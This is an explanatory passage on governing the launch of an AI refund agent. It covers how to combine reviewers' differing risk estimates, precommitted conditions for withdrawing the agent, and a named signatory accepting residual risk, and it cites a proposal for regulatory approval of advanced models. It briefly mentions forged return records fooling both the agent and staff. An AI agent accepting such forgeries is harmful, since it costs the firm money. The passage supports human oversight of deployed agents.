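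When one reviewer estimates a much higher risk than the others, a decision-maker should examine the reason before combining the estimates. Suppose four reviewers put the risk of ruin at 1 in 10,000, and a fifth, who has investigated refund fraud, puts it at 1 in 50. The launch passes on the median (1 in 10,000) and on the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms (about 3 in 10,000), but fails on the ordinary average (about 41 in 10,000). The result depends on the formula, and none of the three accounts for why the reviewers disagree. The other four should revise their estimates if the investigator has seen forged documents get past both an agent and the staff, but she should revise hers if she has misunderstood how the guard works.

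The firm should also decide before the launch what would make it withdraw the agent. It might suspend refunds if more than $20,000 worth of goods is missing at the monthly count, or if another retailer reports an attack using forged return records. Once the agent is earning money, managers will be tempted to treat each warning as an isolated incident. A written condition helps only if someone has the authority to act on it immediately, without first proving fraud. OpenAI has a similar rule for security alerts, under which staff must pause an activity unless they can show that the alarm is false.

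Finally, a named person has to accept the remaining risk. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI models, describes a liquid medicine that an American company sold in 1937 after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody had tested whether it was poisonous, and it killed more than 100 people. A person who has to sign a statement that a product is safe enough to sell has a strong reason to ask which tests support that statement, and would probably have noticed that the laboratory's checks did not show the medicine was safe.

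Whoever signs should be entitled to accept the risk on behalf of those who bear it. The refund firm's directors can accept a risk to the firm's own money. If a model could help attack hospitals, however, its developer is not entitled to accept that risk for the patients. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes requiring a regulator's approval before a company can train or release the most capable models, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can use it.
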